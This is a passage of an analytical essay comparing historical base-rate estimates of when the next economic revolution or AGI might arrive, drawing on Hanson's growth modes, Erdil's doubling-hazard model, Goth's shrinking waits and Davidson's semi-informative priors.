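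Population growth is now slowing. If the population levelled off and output per person kept growing as it has, world output would grow about half as fast as it did in deBoer's lifetime. The chance of a revolution in the next 80 years would then be 11 to 18 percent instead of 20 to 33. Growth would have to fall almost to the pace of the farming era for the chance to drop to the 1.3 percent that the calendar count gives. Gordon's evidence doesn't suggest a slowdown that large. Slow growth also doesn't rule out a revolution, since the Industrial Revolution began in an economy growing far more slowly than today's.

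DeBoer also objects that, by Alexander's reasoning, people in the 1810s, 1860s or 1910s had just as much reason to think their times were extraordinary. Alexander can mostly accept this. His estimate of the chance of a revolution doesn't require the present to be special, because the chance may have been similar in each of those lifetimes. If it was 30 percent in each of the last three lifetimes, there was a 34 percent chance that none of them would contain a revolution.

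*AI and the Economy*, by Kling, reports that deBoer has since offered Alexander a bet that the economy will remain "normal" through February 2029. One condition, listed in *zeshen's shortform* on the forum LessWrong, is that US output must end up no more than 35 percent above its February 2026 level, after inflation. DeBoer has therefore said what evidence he would accept, and that threshold is fairly low, since 35 percent in three years is about 10.5 percent a year, far short of explosive growth. But the bet tests claims about AI much more than Alexander's prior. Even at 8 percent per decade, the chance that a revolution begins within those three years is only 2.5 percent, so deBoer could easily win and Alexander would have almost no reason to lower his 30 percent.

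## The view that revolutions follow the doublings of the economy

Alexander gives every doubling of output the same weight but doesn't count the doublings in each era. Hanson had done so more than twenty years earlier. Open Philanthropy points out that he was the first to study economic output, rather than population, over so long a period. He found that output doubled about nine times while people lived by hunting and seven or eight times while they lived by farming, although the first era lasted two million years and the second only several thousand. If eras end after a similar number of doublings, the industrial era should be ending about now.

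### How Hanson fits the record

Hanson pictures the economy as an old sector and a new one. The new sector grows much faster, but it starts too small to show in the totals. Many things grow faster than the economy for a while, and nearly all slow down as the economy's size limits them. Very rarely, the rest of the economy speeds up instead, and a new growth mode begins.

De Long had relied on forty-year-old guesses for dates before 10,000 BC. Hanson replaced them with two newer estimates, of about 10,000 people in two million BC and half a million around 750,000 BC. His count of doublings in the hunting era depends heavily on the first estimate. A founding population of 5,000 instead of 10,000 would add one doubling.

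Hanson then fitted two kinds of curve. The first is a sum of exponentials, each growing at its own steady rate, and it needs four of them to fit well. All but one have an obvious meaning. The exception doubles every 58 years and is the largest part of the economy from 1730 to 1903. He thinks it appears only because a plain sum makes each switch between modes too sudden.

His second curve has an extra number that controls how sudden each switch is. If x is the output of the old economy and y that of the new one, the total is

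C = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

Economists call this a constant elasticity of substitution, or CES, combination. When a is 1, it is the plain sum. When a is very large, the total is the larger of the two, so growth jumps to the new pace at once. As a falls towards zero, the switch becomes slower. The best fit has a at 2.4 for the start of farming and 0.094 for the start of industry. Hanson's explanation is that farming displaced hunting quickly because the two competed for land and labour, while better farming freed workers for industry and industry in turn improved farming.

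The CES curve, which he prefers, needs only three modes.

| Mode | Doubling time | Largest part of the economy from | Speed-up over the previous mode | Doublings of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | about 150 times | 8.9 |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | about 250 times | 7.6 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | about 140 times | more than 9.2 |

Hanson calculates the speed-up for hunting by comparing its growth with that of animal brains, which he treats as the mode that came before the human economy. Animals became common in the fossil record about 550 million years ago. Since then the largest brains have doubled in size about every 34 million years, for a total of about 16 doublings. Hanson admits that brain size isn't comparable with output.

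Both curves match the 54 data points with an average error below 2 percent, but each has eight adjustable numbers. Critics dispute whether the modes are real. One reason, given by a commenter on *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, is that Hanson never systematically measures the quality of the fit.

Hanson's CES curve has looked worse since he published it. Nobody has ever seen the world economy double every 6.3 years. Hanson's explanation was that the world was midway through a long transition, but then growth should have kept rising. The fit has the old and new parts of the economy becoming equal in 2020. At that point the formula averages the two modes' growth rates, which gives a doubling about every 12.5 years. Alexander's figures imply a doubling every 27 years since the early 1980s. His series and De Long's may measure output differently, but that is unlikely to explain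 a gap of more than a factor of two.

Hanson tested both curves by refitting them to the data up to 1900. The sum of exponentials predicted that output would rise 35-fold by 2000, and it rose 37-fold. The CES curve predicted only a 22-fold rise, mainly because it placed the switch to industry around 2060. He concluded that such fits are better at estimating growth rates than dates. Neither test shows that the method can predict a new mode, because the industrial one was well under way by 1900.

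### When the next mode would arrive

Hanson forecasts the next switch by assuming that it will resemble earlier ones in how much the economy grows beforehand and how much faster it grows afterwards. Each past mode then gives one possible date for the switch.

| Curve and what he counts | Dates if industry lasts as long as an earlier economic mode | Date if it lasts as long as brain growth |
|---|---|---|
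| Sum of exponentials, doublings of output | 1963, 2032, 2066 | 2162 |
| CES, doublings of output | 1976, 1996 | 2072 |
| CES, doublings of each mode while it is the largest | 2067, 2075 | 2120 |

Three of the ten dates had already passed in 2000. Five of the rest fall before 2100, which is the basis for his forecast of a new mode within a century. The dates come from only a few past values used in several ways, so the agreement among the later ones is weaker support than it seems.

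By the same procedure, the CES curve implies that output in the next mode would double every 1.3, 2.1 or 2.3 weeks. Hanson calls this "a remarkably precise estimate of an amazingly fast growth rate". The estimate is precise because the three speed-ups in the earlier table happen to be similar. It is so fast partly because he applies them to a 6.3-year doubling time that nobody has observed. Applying them to a 15-year doubling time gives three to five weeks. The sum of exponentials gives doubling times from under three weeks to four years.

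Even a much slower mode, with output doubling every two years, would last only 40 years if output doubled twenty times. No mode so far has had that many doublings. Hanson thinks growth would then run into physical limits within a few decades at most.

A forecaster in 1700 who knew of the hunting era and had Hanson's figures could have tried the same method. She would have expected farming to last 8.9 doublings, when it lasted 7.6. That is an error of only 1.3 doublings, but at 909 years per doubling, her forecast would have been almost 1,200 years too late. With output now doubling every 20 years, the same error would be only 26 years. So the method could be useful now, though it would have been useless then, provided that the number of doublings in each era is similar for a reason and not by coincidence.

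Hanson became more cautious as he revised the paper. In the May 2000 version, he wrote that the world economy "will likely see" a dramatic change within the next century. In a later version, which Cold Takes quotes, he wrote that it "could see" one. In the December 2000 abstract, he wrote only that the record "weakly suggests" a new mode might appear in that time. Karnofsky thinks the forecast is a reasonable best guess, but sees no strong reason for growth modes to follow any particular pattern.

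### Hanson's other dates

Hanson has also given a date of about 2150, but he got it from a different theory. Hanson (1998), in *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, asks what would make people invest enough for growth to become extremely fast. Let x be the fraction of capital that goes into making more capital, divided by the fraction of the returns that investors keep for themselves. Let p be the rate at which people discount the future, about 3 percent a year, and n the growth rate of population, then about 1.4 percent. With his standard assumption about how much people dislike risk, total output grows at the rate

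G = x(p − n)/(1 − x)

He estimates that x was 34 percent in 1825, 50 percent in 1905 and 68 percent in 1995. The 1995 value gives growth of 3.4 percent a year. At 95 percent, growth would be about 30 percent a year, and it would increase without limit as x approached 100 percent. By these estimates, x has been rising by about a fifth of a percentage point a year. At that pace, it would reach 100 percent around 2150.

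The philosopher Nick Bostrom objected in a published comment that only three of the data points were any good. He also suggested that people might have saved more just because saving had become safer. Hanson agreed that the extrapolation was "especially problematic" and said he didn't expect better data to show the same straight line.

In *Long-Run Growth Trends* (1998), a message sent to a mailing list four days after the date printed on that essay, he used growth modes to suggest that a switch might come "within the next 50 years or so". That would be by about 2048, a century earlier than his other date. The economy's doubling time would then be between one month and four years. In *Singulatarian in Spite of Myself?* (2000), he told the list that his revised paper "basically" predicted a singularity in the next century.

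His later comments about AI suggest a longer wait. Bergal (2019) reported after a conversation with him that he thought human-level AI was a century or even several centuries away. The notes in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* record his estimate as "at least a century". He expected progress in AI to come in many small steps, and so to give plenty of warning. These estimates are for AI, and a new growth mode could arrive at a different time. But he also thinks machine intelligence is the most likely cause of the next mode, so by 2019 he seems to have expected that mode later than his paper suggests.

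### Turning the doublings into a probability

Ege Erdil, a forecaster, uses Hanson's counts to work out a probability, which a list of possible dates doesn't provide. He takes the hunting phase to have lasted 8.9 doublings, the farming phase 7.5, and the industrial phase about 10 so far.

Erdil assumes a constant hazard per doubling of the economy. If the rate is λ per doubling, the chance that a phase lasts longer than n doublings is exp(−λn). He starts with a range of possible rates and uses the three phases to update how likely each one is, rather than fixing the rate at its observed value.

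He starts with a Jeffreys prior, a standard choice for someone who knows nothing about a quantity. For a rate λ, the prior's weight is proportional to 1/λ, so a rate between 1 and 2 percent is as likely as one between 10 and 20 percent.

Each phase that has ended multiplies this weight by the probability of ending when it did, which is λ exp(−8.9λ) for hunting and λ exp(−7.5λ) for farming. The industrial phase hasn't ended, so it contributes only the probability of lasting this long, exp(−10λ). Multiplying everything together leaves a weight proportional to

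λ × exp(−26.4λ)

where 26.4 is the total number of doublings. Averaging exp(−λn) over all rates with these weights gives the chance of no revolution in the next n doublings:

(26.4/(26.4 + n))²

Erdil used random sampling to estimate that the chance of a revolution within two doublings is about 14 percent, and the formula gives the same figure. With output doubling every 20 years, a decade is half a doubling and an 80-year lifetime is four doublings. The chance is therefore 3.7 percent for a decade and about 25 percent for a lifetime.

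The lifetime figure is close to the 20 percent in the bottom row of the table correcting Alexander's estimate, which also used 26.4 doublings. Nearly all the difference comes from the assumed pace of growth. Erdil's method gives 19 percent for a lifetime if output doubles every 27 years, and 31 percent if it doubles every 15 years.

### What uncertainty about the rate does

Two revolutions in 26.4 doublings is a rate of about 7.6 percent per doubling. The table compares the chance of a revolution at exactly that rate with the chances under Erdil's two main models, which treat the rate as unknown.

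| Doublings ahead | Years, at 20 per doubling | Rate known | Rate uncertain | Rate uncertain, heavy tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | 3.7% | 3.7% | 1.3% |
| 2 | 40 | 14% | 14% | 4.7% |
| 4 | 80 | 26% | 25% | 8.5% |
| 10 | 200 | 53% | 47% | 17% |
| 40 | 800 | 95% | 84% | 33% |

Uncertainty about the rate of revolutions hardly changes the probability of one within a decade or a lifetime, but it lowers the probability over several centuries. Over that long a period, a high rate already puts the probability near 100 percent, so an even higher rate can't add much. If the rate is low, there may be no revolution even after 800 years. Low rates therefore reduce the average probability by more than high rates raise it.

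Each doubling of the economy without a revolution is evidence for a lower rate of revolutions. In Erdil's model, the estimated rate after n more such doublings is 2/(26.4 + n), which falls from 7.6 percent per doubling now to 5.5 percent after ten more.

Erdil gives a rough median of seven more doublings before the next revolution. This assumes a constant rate of about 10 percent per doubling, which he says is rather optimistic. A rate of 7.6 percent gives a median of nine doublings, and his full model gives eleven, or about 220 years.

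The last column of the table comes from a model with a heavy tail, in which extremely long phases are much more likely. Erdil uses a Pareto distribution, which is often used for the sizes of cities and fortunes, where a few are enormously larger than the rest. In this model, a phase that has already lasted a long time will probably last much longer. A phase that has reached 10 doublings is about as likely to reach 20 as one that has reached 20 is to reach 40. With a constant hazard, the second is much less likely because the phase must last for 20 more doublings instead of 10.

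The median wait in the heavy-tailed model is about 175 more doublings, or 3,500 years. Erdil rejects the model because doublings compound. After 175 of them, output would be about 10^52 times what it is today, and the model gives a real chance to thousands of doublings, which physics may not allow. His objection is convincing for the far future but weaker for the next 80 years, because a person can think long phases are fairly common without believing in thousands of doublings. Giving the heavy-tailed model a weight of one-fifth would lower the estimated chance of a revolution within a lifetime from 25 to 21 percent.

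The choice of prior also matters more than it would with a longer record. The chance of a revolution in a lifetime is 35 percent if every rate is assumed equally likely at the outset, and 13 percent if every average wait is. Both priors are meant to express ignorance, and the Jeffreys prior falls between them. Erdil's 25 percent is a reasonable middle figure, but two past phases are too few to show that it is better than 15 or 35 percent.

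### Whether the next revolution is overdue

Hanson and Erdil use nearly the same numbers but treat the past ten doublings differently. Hanson's method assumes that a mode lasts about as many doublings as earlier ones did, so the next revolution is already overdue. In Erdil's method, ten doublings without a revolution don't make one more likely in the next doubling, and if anything make it less likely.

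Revolutions might be regularly spaced, as Hanson expects, because a new mode is impossible until the economy reaches a certain size, density or level of technology, or because the number of chances to discover one grows with the size of the economy. In the second case, most of the chances would come late in a mode, when the economy is largest, so the switch would tend to happen near a particular size. In both cases, the hazard would rise as the economy grew, and Erdil's constant rate would be too low for the late part of a mode.

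The record gives this view a little support. If revolutions came at random with respect to doublings, two phases would be as similar in length as 8.9 and 7.5 doublings only about one time in twelve. But the industrial phase has now lasted more doublings than either, so any such regularity must be loose. Erdil also tried a model that allows either regular or irregular spacing, and it gave somewhat later dates than his constant-rate model.

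### How much evidence it would take

Erdil then asks what would justify expecting a revolution within two doublings, or about 40 years. A 14 percent chance is odds of roughly one to six, so evidence with a Bayes factor of about 6 would make the odds even.

The same calculation gives a factor of 3 for an even chance within a lifetime and about 26 for an even chance within a decade. A factor of 6 is a modest requirement. In MacAskill's example, a clinical trial that only just reaches statistical significance has a Bayes factor of 3, so two independent trials like it would together exceed 6. By contrast, the calendar count since farming began required a factor of 75 for an even chance within a lifetime.

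Erdil thought the evidence from AI came "nowhere close" to a factor of 6. He was responding to Bio Anchors, a forecast that uses the human brain to estimate how large an AI system would have to be. By Karnofsky's summary, it gave even odds of transformative AI by 2055. Erdil didn't dispute that the world looked about as one would expect two to five doublings before a revolution, but he thought the forecast left out the prior. If the world would look much the same eight or ten doublings before a revolution, the evidence can fit an early date best and still be too weak to make that date likely. He doubted that trends in computing power were strong evidence, because it was very uncertain whether a large enough AI system would transform the economy. But he gave AI a 65 percent chance of being the cause if a revolution came in the next hundred years or so.

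His judgement of the evidence is out of date because he made it before the AI systems of the last few years existed. The factor of 6 is still current, since the economy has grown by only a fraction of a doubling since then.

### How much warning there would be

The world economy is not visibly accelerating, but Erdil thinks this is very little evidence that no revolution is near. He estimates that past transitions became visible less than half a doubling of the economy before they happened, which is less than a decade at today's pace. If so, ordinary growth now is evidence only against a revolution in the next few years, which is already unlikely under his model.

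Hanson's simulation of a new mode shows how short the warning could be. He gives the new mode a doubling time of 2.3 weeks, the slowest of his three CES estimates, and a transition as gradual as the one to industry. He supposes that the new mode first becomes noticeable in 2041, when it raises the growth rate by 6 percent of its previous value, for example from 4 percent to 4.24 percent. The year before, it raises the rate by less than 0.4 percent of its value. By 2047 the economy has grown by a larger factor than it did from two million BC to 2040.

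The rule of half a doubling works only if the warning before a transition shrinks along with the economy's doubling time. Half a doubling was more than 100,000 years in the hunting era and about 450 years in the farming era. If people need a fixed number of years to notice a change, or to build the machines that cause it, the next transition could take several doublings of the present economy and still be quick by historical standards.

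Total output may also be the wrong place to look. If Hanson's picture is right, the new sector should already be growing at something like its eventual pace while it is still small. His possible example is science, where the number of journals has doubled about every 15 years since roughly 1750, a time when world output took about a century to double. Someone who had known to count journals might have seen the industrial pace of growth more than a century before the whole economy reached it. Erdil replies, in effect, that nobody would have known which sector to watch, because industry wasn't growing unusually fast in 1400 and a person living then had no reason to pick it out.

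Hanson's candidate in 2000 was computer hardware, which had been doubling every one to two years for decades, though he called this only suggestive. He also says that most things that grow faster than the economy eventually slow down, so fast growth in one sector is a sign of a new mode only if that sector can grow to make up most of the economy.

### Waits that shrink by a constant factor

Aidan Goth gets a date without measuring output at all. In *The next technological revolution could come this century*, he compares the waits between revolutions. *Homo sapiens* appeared about 3,000 centuries ago and farming began about 100 centuries ago, a wait of 2,900 centuries. The wait from farming to industry was about 88 centuries, or 33 times shorter. If the next wait is shorter by the same factor, it will be

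88 × 88/2,900 = 2.7 centuries

He puts the Industrial Revolution about two centuries ago, so the next one would come in about 70 years.

The same reasoning gives an estimate of how long the next revolution would take. Goth estimates that the switch to farming took about 2,000 years in a given place and that the Industrial Revolution took about 80 years in Britain. If the length shrinks by the same factor again, the next revolution would take about three years. He didn't research the farming figure thoroughly, though, and if that switch took 200 years, the next revolution would take about 30.

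Goth describes this as a quick note. He says that two revolutions are too few to judge, even by eye, whether the waits for revolutions shrink by a constant factor, and that he assumed they do because that was simplest. He thinks such a prior is probably no use for forecasting, because other evidence should count for far more. He aims to show that history doesn't make a revolution this century so unlikely that only overwhelming evidence could support it. To connect this with the debate about the most important century, he treats the claim that a revolution will happen this century as roughly the same as the claim that this century is the most important, while acknowledging that they differ.

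His caution is justified, because small changes in the inputs move the date a great deal. Farming took about 20 centuries to become established in a given place, and his figure of 88 centuries is measured from roughly halfway through that period. The wait to industry was 98 centuries if measured from the start of farming, which would put the next revolution about 130 years away. If he measured from when farming was established in the first places, the wait would be 78 centuries and the next revolution would be 10 years away. If the count starts with Hanson's first hunters two million years ago instead of *Homo sapiens*, the next revolution should have come in the nineteenth century.

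The pattern also can't continue for long. If the next revolution came when the pattern predicts, another would follow about eight years later, and a third about three months after that. Goth's argument only needs the factor to hold once more, but the calculation doesn't explain why it should fail after that.

He does offer a reason for the waits to shrink. If revolutions arrive at random as people live and try things out, with an average wait of a fixed number of person-years, then each wait takes fewer calendar years while the population grows. Goth's simulations suggest that the waits shrink by a constant factor if the population's growth rate is proportional to its size, as it roughly was until recently.

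Population growth no longer follows that pattern, so this reason supports the previous section's count of years lived rather than another 33-fold reduction. Two revolutions in 1.5 trillion years of life is one per 750 billion years of life, which today's population will live in about 90 years. That is close to Goth's 70 years, but it is an average wait from now, and it would stay at about 90 years as long as the population stayed the same size.

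## The view that effort spent on AI should be counted

Researchers have been trying to build AGI since 1956, whereas years pass, people are born and output grows whether or not anyone is trying to start a revolution. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) asks how likely these researchers are to succeed, given only how long and how hard they have tried. He imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956 and has since received one update a year, from which she learns how many people work on AI, how much computing power they use, and that they haven't built AGI yet. She knows nothing about what AI systems can do. He asks what chance she should give AGI of arriving by the end of 2036.

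### Laplace's rule and its 20 percent

Davidson starts with Laplace's rule, which Ord used for pivotal events in history. After n failures, the rule gives the next attempt a 1/(n + 2) chance of success. This is the fraction of successes in the record after adding two imaginary attempts, one a success and one a failure.

By the end of 2020, researchers had failed to build AGI for 64 years. The rule gives a 65/66 chance that they fail again in 2021. If they do, the chance of failure in 2022 is 66/67, and so on up to 80/81 in 2036. Multiplying these 16 fractions cancels everything except 65/81, which is 80 percent. That leaves a 20 percent chance of AGI by 2036.

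In 1956, with no failures on record, the rule would have given a 50 percent chance of AGI in the first year of research and a 91 percent chance within ten years. Anyone could have known then that ambitious research projects rarely succeed in their first year. Because the rule's starting estimate is far too high, its estimate after 64 failures is still too high.

Its early forecasts also depend on an arbitrary choice of how long each attempt lasts. The chance of AGI within the first ten years falls to 83 percent if an attempt lasts two years instead of one, and rises to 99 percent if it lasts a month.

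Davidson distrusts any argument that something will probably last about Y more years because it has already lasted Y years. By that reasoning, a building that went up a month ago will probably come down in about a month. People know that buildings usually last longer, but Laplace's rule ignores such knowledge.

### The four inputs

Davidson keeps the structure of Laplace's rule but lets the user choose four things that the rule fixes. The first two are when to start counting and what counts as one attempt, which he calls a trial. The third is the first-trial probability, the chance of success on the first attempt. The fourth is the number of virtual successes, the imaginary successes added to the record, which controls how fast failures lower the estimate.

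Write the first-trial probability as 1/N and the number of virtual successes as v. After n failures, the chance that the next trial succeeds is

1/(N + n/v)

Laplace's rule is the case where N is 2 and v is 1. When v is 1, the fractions cancel as before, and the chance of at least one success in the next m trials is

m/(N + n + m − 1)

Davidson's central choice for N is 300. With 64 years of failure and 16 years to go, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 16/379, or 4.2 percent. The table gives his results for other choices of N. The last two columns show the results of the same formula from the start of 2027, after 70 years of failure.

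| First-trial probability | AGI by 2036, as seen from 2020 | In a decade from 2027 | In 80 years from 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/50 | 12% | 7.8% | 40% |
| 1/100 | 8.9% | 5.6% | 32% |
| 1/300 | 4.2% | 2.6% | 18% |
| 1/1000 | 1.5% | 0.9% | 7% |
| 1/3000 | 0.5% | 0.3% | 2.5% |

The first-trial probability matters far more than the record of failure. If N is 300, 64 years of failure lower the yearly chance only from 1 in 300 to 1 in 364. That researchers have tried for ages and got nowhere is therefore a weak argument for a very low figure. To justify such a figure, a sceptic has to argue that AGI already looked likely to take many centuries before research began.

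The number of virtual successes makes less difference within a sensible range. Suppose the chance starts at 1 in 100 a year and 50 years of failure follow. With a tenth of a virtual success, the chance falls to 1 in 600. Davidson thinks this drop is much too large, because 50 years of failure would be unsurprising at the starting odds. With ten virtual successes, the chance falls only to 1 in 105. He prefers a value between a half and one. In his central case, using a half instead of one lowers the chance of AGI by 2036 from 4.2 to 3.6 percent.

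In this framework, an ancient start date has little effect unless every year counts equally, as on a calendar clock. Starting the count in 5000 BC, on the grounds that people have been trying to automate their work since civilisation began, would then add almost 7,000 failures and cut the central estimate to 0.22 percent. Davidson objects, much as Alexander later did to deBoer, that far less progress happened in an ancient year than in a modern one. When he weights each year by world population, economic growth, or growth in French output per person, the years before 1956 amount to between 139 and 220 trials, and the estimate is about 3 percent.

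### Where the first-trial probability comes from

Davidson chooses the first-trial probability by comparing AGI with four classes of past or hoped-for achievements. He thinks the argument from each class is weak and that a reasonable person's numbers could differ from his by a factor of three or more.

| Reference class | What it suggests for the first year | How informative he finds it |
|---|---|---|
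| Ambitious but feasible technology that a serious scientific field is trying to build | above 1/3000; 1/300 if cautious, 1/50 if optimistic | most |
| Development that transforms work and society | below 1/130 | somewhat |
| High-impact technology that some field was trying to build in 2020 | below 1/100, or below 1/300 on a stricter view | weakly |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | about 1/170 | least |

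For ambitious technology, he lists 11 successes with a median completion time of 75 years. The list leaves out fields that failed, so his cautious figure allows only a 25 percent chance of success in the first century, which corresponds to 1/300. He uses the class of technologies under development in 2020 to check for absurd results. If ten fields were each trying to build a transformative technology, and each had a high yearly chance of success, the world should expect several such technologies every decade. The figure for conjectures has the best data, but proving a theorem is not much like building AGI.

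People often object that AGI is unrealistic because it would change the world so much. Davidson quantifies this objection by treating AGI as one of a class of transformative developments. He assumes that two such developments have occurred so far, and that the chance of another in any year is proportional to that year's technological progress. From this he gets an upper limit of 1 in 130 on the annual chance of AGI. It is an upper limit because AGI is only one of the things that could transform society, so it must be less likely than a transformative development of any kind.

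Alexander made nearly the same assumptions three years later and got similar results. A constant chance of 1 in 130 a year comes to 7.4 percent over a decade and 46 percent over 80 years, while Alexander's uncorrected estimate gives 8 and 48 percent. Correcting Alexander's figures would lower the limit. With two revolutions in the roughly 15 doublings since shortly before farming, and output doubling every 27 years, the chance is about 1 in 200 a year. Hanson's longer series gives about 1 in 350.

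Davidson's central estimate of the chance of AGI, after 64 years of failure to build it, is 1 in 364 a year. If the rate for all transformative developments is 1 in 130, AGI accounts for 36 percent of it and other causes account for the rest. If the rate is 1 in 350, AGI accounts for almost all of it. Someone who uses Hanson's series and accepts the limit would have to lower the estimate for AGI or be nearly certain that AI will cause the next revolution.

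She could also reject the limit, and there are two good reasons to treat it loosely. First, AGI might arrive without speeding up growth as much as farming or industry did, in which case the rate of revolutions doesn't limit how likely AGI is. Second, the existence of a large field working towards AGI is evidence about the rate. In 1700 there were no thousands of well-funded specialists trying to build the next economy, so a rate drawn from the past may be too low for a period in which they exist. Davidson gives a different reason for caution, which is that AGI may have more impact than any past development.

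Weighing all four classes informally, he settles on a range of 1/1000 to 1/100, with 1/300 as his best single figure, "perhaps higher".

### Counting researchers and computing power

A calendar year is a poor measure of effort if the field is growing. Davidson therefore also defines a trial as a 1 percent increase in the total years researchers have spent on AI. He uses a percentage because he is unsure of even the order of magnitude of the work AGI needs. If each year of a researcher's work counted as a trial, nearly all the probability would fall within about 20 years, because the field is growing exponentially.

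He supports this choice with a standard model of research by the economist Charles Jones. Let A be the level of AI technology, L the number of researchers, and δ a constant:

dA/dt = δ × L × A^φ

The exponent φ describes whether past progress makes further progress easier or harder. Over the twentieth century, the number of researchers grew exponentially while technology advanced at a roughly steady rate, which implies that φ is below 1. Solving the equation then shows that A is proportional to R^(1/(1 − φ)), where R is the total of researcher-years so far. Each 1 percent rise in R therefore raises A by a fixed percentage, which is about 2 percent if φ is 0.5. The last step is to assume that each 1 percent of technical progress is equally likely to produce AGI.

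Counting effort makes the estimate depend on how fast the field grows. The effective number of researchers in the United States grew by 4.3 percent a year from 1930 to 2014, and Davidson takes this as the normal pace for the fields behind his 1/300. Published AI papers grew by about 11 percent a year over the two decades before 2019. At that pace, a calendar year of AI research contains about two and a half times as many trials as a year in an ordinary field. Measured in ordinary years, the 64 past failures become about 159, and the 16 trials still to come by 2036 become about 40. The estimate rises to 8 percent, because the 300 in the formula stays the same and the added future trials therefore raise the estimate more than the added failures lower it.

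For computing power, a trial is a 1 percent increase in the most computation anyone has used to develop a single AI system. To link this to his earlier figures, Davidson estimates how much computation is equivalent to one doubling of research. He uses an OpenAI study of image recognition, which found that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given result 44-fold in seven years, or about five and a half halvings. Total researcher-years roughly doubled over the same period, so he treats one doubling of research as equivalent to about five doublings of computation.

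This method gives a 7 percent chance of AGI by 2036 if the most expensive training run by then costs $100 million, and 13 percent if it costs $100 billion. He also tries methods based on biology. One assumes a 50 percent chance of AGI by the time a training run uses as much computation as a human brain does in its first 30 years, and another uses the computation in the nervous systems of all animals throughout evolution. These methods give higher figures, partly because some start counting only when computers became powerful enough to run something like a brain, and so leave out most past failures. Averaging the methods gives 15 percent. He admits that the biological assumptions depart from the spirit of an estimate based only on effort.

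| What counts as effort | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar years | 1% | 4% | 9% |
| Researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% |
| Computing power | 2% | 15% | 22% |

Davidson combines the three clocks by starting with 30 percent weight on each and 10 percent on AGI being impossible. He then adjusts the weights for the lack of AGI so far. If two versions start with equal weight, and one gave a 50 percent chance of no AGI by 2020 while the other gave 25 percent, the first ends up with twice the weight of the second. This method gives an 8 percent chance of AGI by 2036 and a 20 percent chance by 2100. Across his combinations of inputs, the chance ranges from 1 to 18 percent by 2036 and from 5 to 35 percent by 2100.

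The period from the end of 2020 to 2100 is 80 years, so his figure for a lifetime is 20 percent. Two-fifths of that probability falls in the first 16 years. He expected the number of researchers to grow more slowly after 2036 and spending on computation to level off, so each later year would contain fewer trials.

These figures are for AGI. If AGI had an even chance of speeding up growth enough to bring a revolution, a 20 percent chance of AGI within a lifetime would mean a 10 percent chance of an AI revolution. Davidson took up the question of whether AGI would speed up growth that much in a separate report.

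### Objections

The framework makes success most likely in the first year and less likely in every year after it, which can't be right for something that takes many steps. Davidson answers this objection partly in a reply to Alan Hájek and Jeremy Strasser, two philosophers who reviewed his report. He also built a version in which AGI needs several independent achievements. For a fair comparison, he gave it the same chance of AGI in the first hundred years as the simple version. The chance in the early decades fell, but the chance by 2036 rose from 4.2 percent to 5.4 percent with two achievements and 6.9 percent with a hundred.

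It rose because he made no assumption about how many achievements were still missing in 2020, which strongly favors the optimist. Another of his calculations supposes that three independent achievements are still missing after 64 years of work on each. Even with Laplace's generous first-year chance of 50 percent, the probability of completing all three by 2036 is only 0.8 percent, compared with 20 percent if only one were missing. By 2120 the probability of completing all three is 22 percent. Evidence about how many separate problems remain could therefore outweigh most of the framework's inputs, in either direction.

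Another academic reviewer thought the central estimate, then about 7 percent, was probably as reasonable as any other single figure, but wouldn't have bet money on it. The reviewer mainly objected to using a single figure at all. A coin known to be fair and a coin of unknown bias both get a probability of one half, though a person knows much more about the fair coin. The reviewer also pointed to events the model leaves out, such as a government turning against AI research or a country attacking a rival that has made a breakthrough. Davidson accepted that the results are one perspective and leave out considerations nobody has thought of.

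Hanson (2020), in *Review of “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, contrasts an ideal mathematical paper, which states its assumptions clearly at the start, with one where "key assumptions are scattered throughout". This contrast is relevant to the 8 percent, which depends on many judgements, including weights that Davidson set by intuition. The simpler calendar-year estimate is easier to check, since a reader who rejects 1/300 can put her own number into the formula.

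A reader who commented on *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, a visual guide to the report, calls the framework "useless" because they doubt that research has a clear-cut first trial, or that such a trial could have a sensible probability. But the framework doesn't need a real first trial. With one virtual success, a first-trial probability of 1/300 is equivalent to giving AGI an even chance of arriving within 299 years of steady effort. People can have a view about that, whether they divide the effort into years or months. It is harder to answer the objection that they may have little basis for choosing 300 years over 100 or 1,000, which Davidson concedes by giving a range.

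He also considers whether the method would make absurd events look likely, such as someone finding the philosopher's stone. He replies that the inputs would differ, because no serious scientific field is looking for the stone and people have failed to find it for many centuries. There is also much more reason to think the stone impossible than to think general intelligence impossible, since human beings have it.

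### What has changed since 2021

Davidson warned that his near-term figures were too high, because his imagined recluse doesn't know how far the AI of 2020 was from AGI. As a simple correction, he assumed that AGI wouldn't arrive by 2025, which lowered his estimate for 2036 from 8.0 to 4.6 percent. AGI in his demanding sense did not arrive by 2025, so the framework now gives 4.6 percent if its other inputs are unchanged.

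Some of his assumptions are out of date. The largest training run he knew of, for OpenAI's GPT-3, used about $4.6 million of computation. He cautiously assumed that the largest run by 2036 would cost $100 million. In 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that training GPT-4 had cost more than that, so spending passed the cautious figure 13 years early. His central case assumed a $1 billion run by 2036 and a hundredfold fall in the price of computation. Together these would let the computation used in the largest run grow about 20,000-fold in 16 years.

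Faster growth in computation adds chances of success, but each past increase that didn't produce AGI counts as another failure and lowers the estimate. Suppose the largest run now uses 1,000 times as much computation as GPT-3 did, and the largest run in 2036 will use 1,000 times as much again. In the method that links computation to research, the first-trial probability of 1/300 corresponds to an even chance of AGI within about 27 tenfold increases from 1956. Nearly 18 of these had happened by 2020, and nearly 21 would have happened by now. The chance of AGI during the next three is then 3/(27 + 21 + 3), or about 6 percent, which is only slightly lower than it would be without the failures since 2020.

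The growth rate for researchers also needs updating. Davidson used 11 percent a year, but his sources ranged from 3 to 21 percent, and attendance at the largest AI conferences grew by 21 percent a year from 2011 to 2018. With 21 percent growth, the researcher-year estimate for 2036, still counting from 2020, would rise from 8 to 11 percent.

Even large changes in these inputs move the central estimates by only a few percentage points. In this framework, faster growth in effort means more trials per year but hardly changes the chance that each one succeeds. If effort were the only evidence, a boom in AI spending would justify only a modest increase in the probability of AGI, and the increase would last only as long as the boom.

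## Whether history contains separate revolutions, and how many

Nearly every estimate so far assumes there have been two revolutions. Other scholars count five or 24. Some economists think growth has been speeding up all along, in which case there are no separate events to count.

### Longer lists

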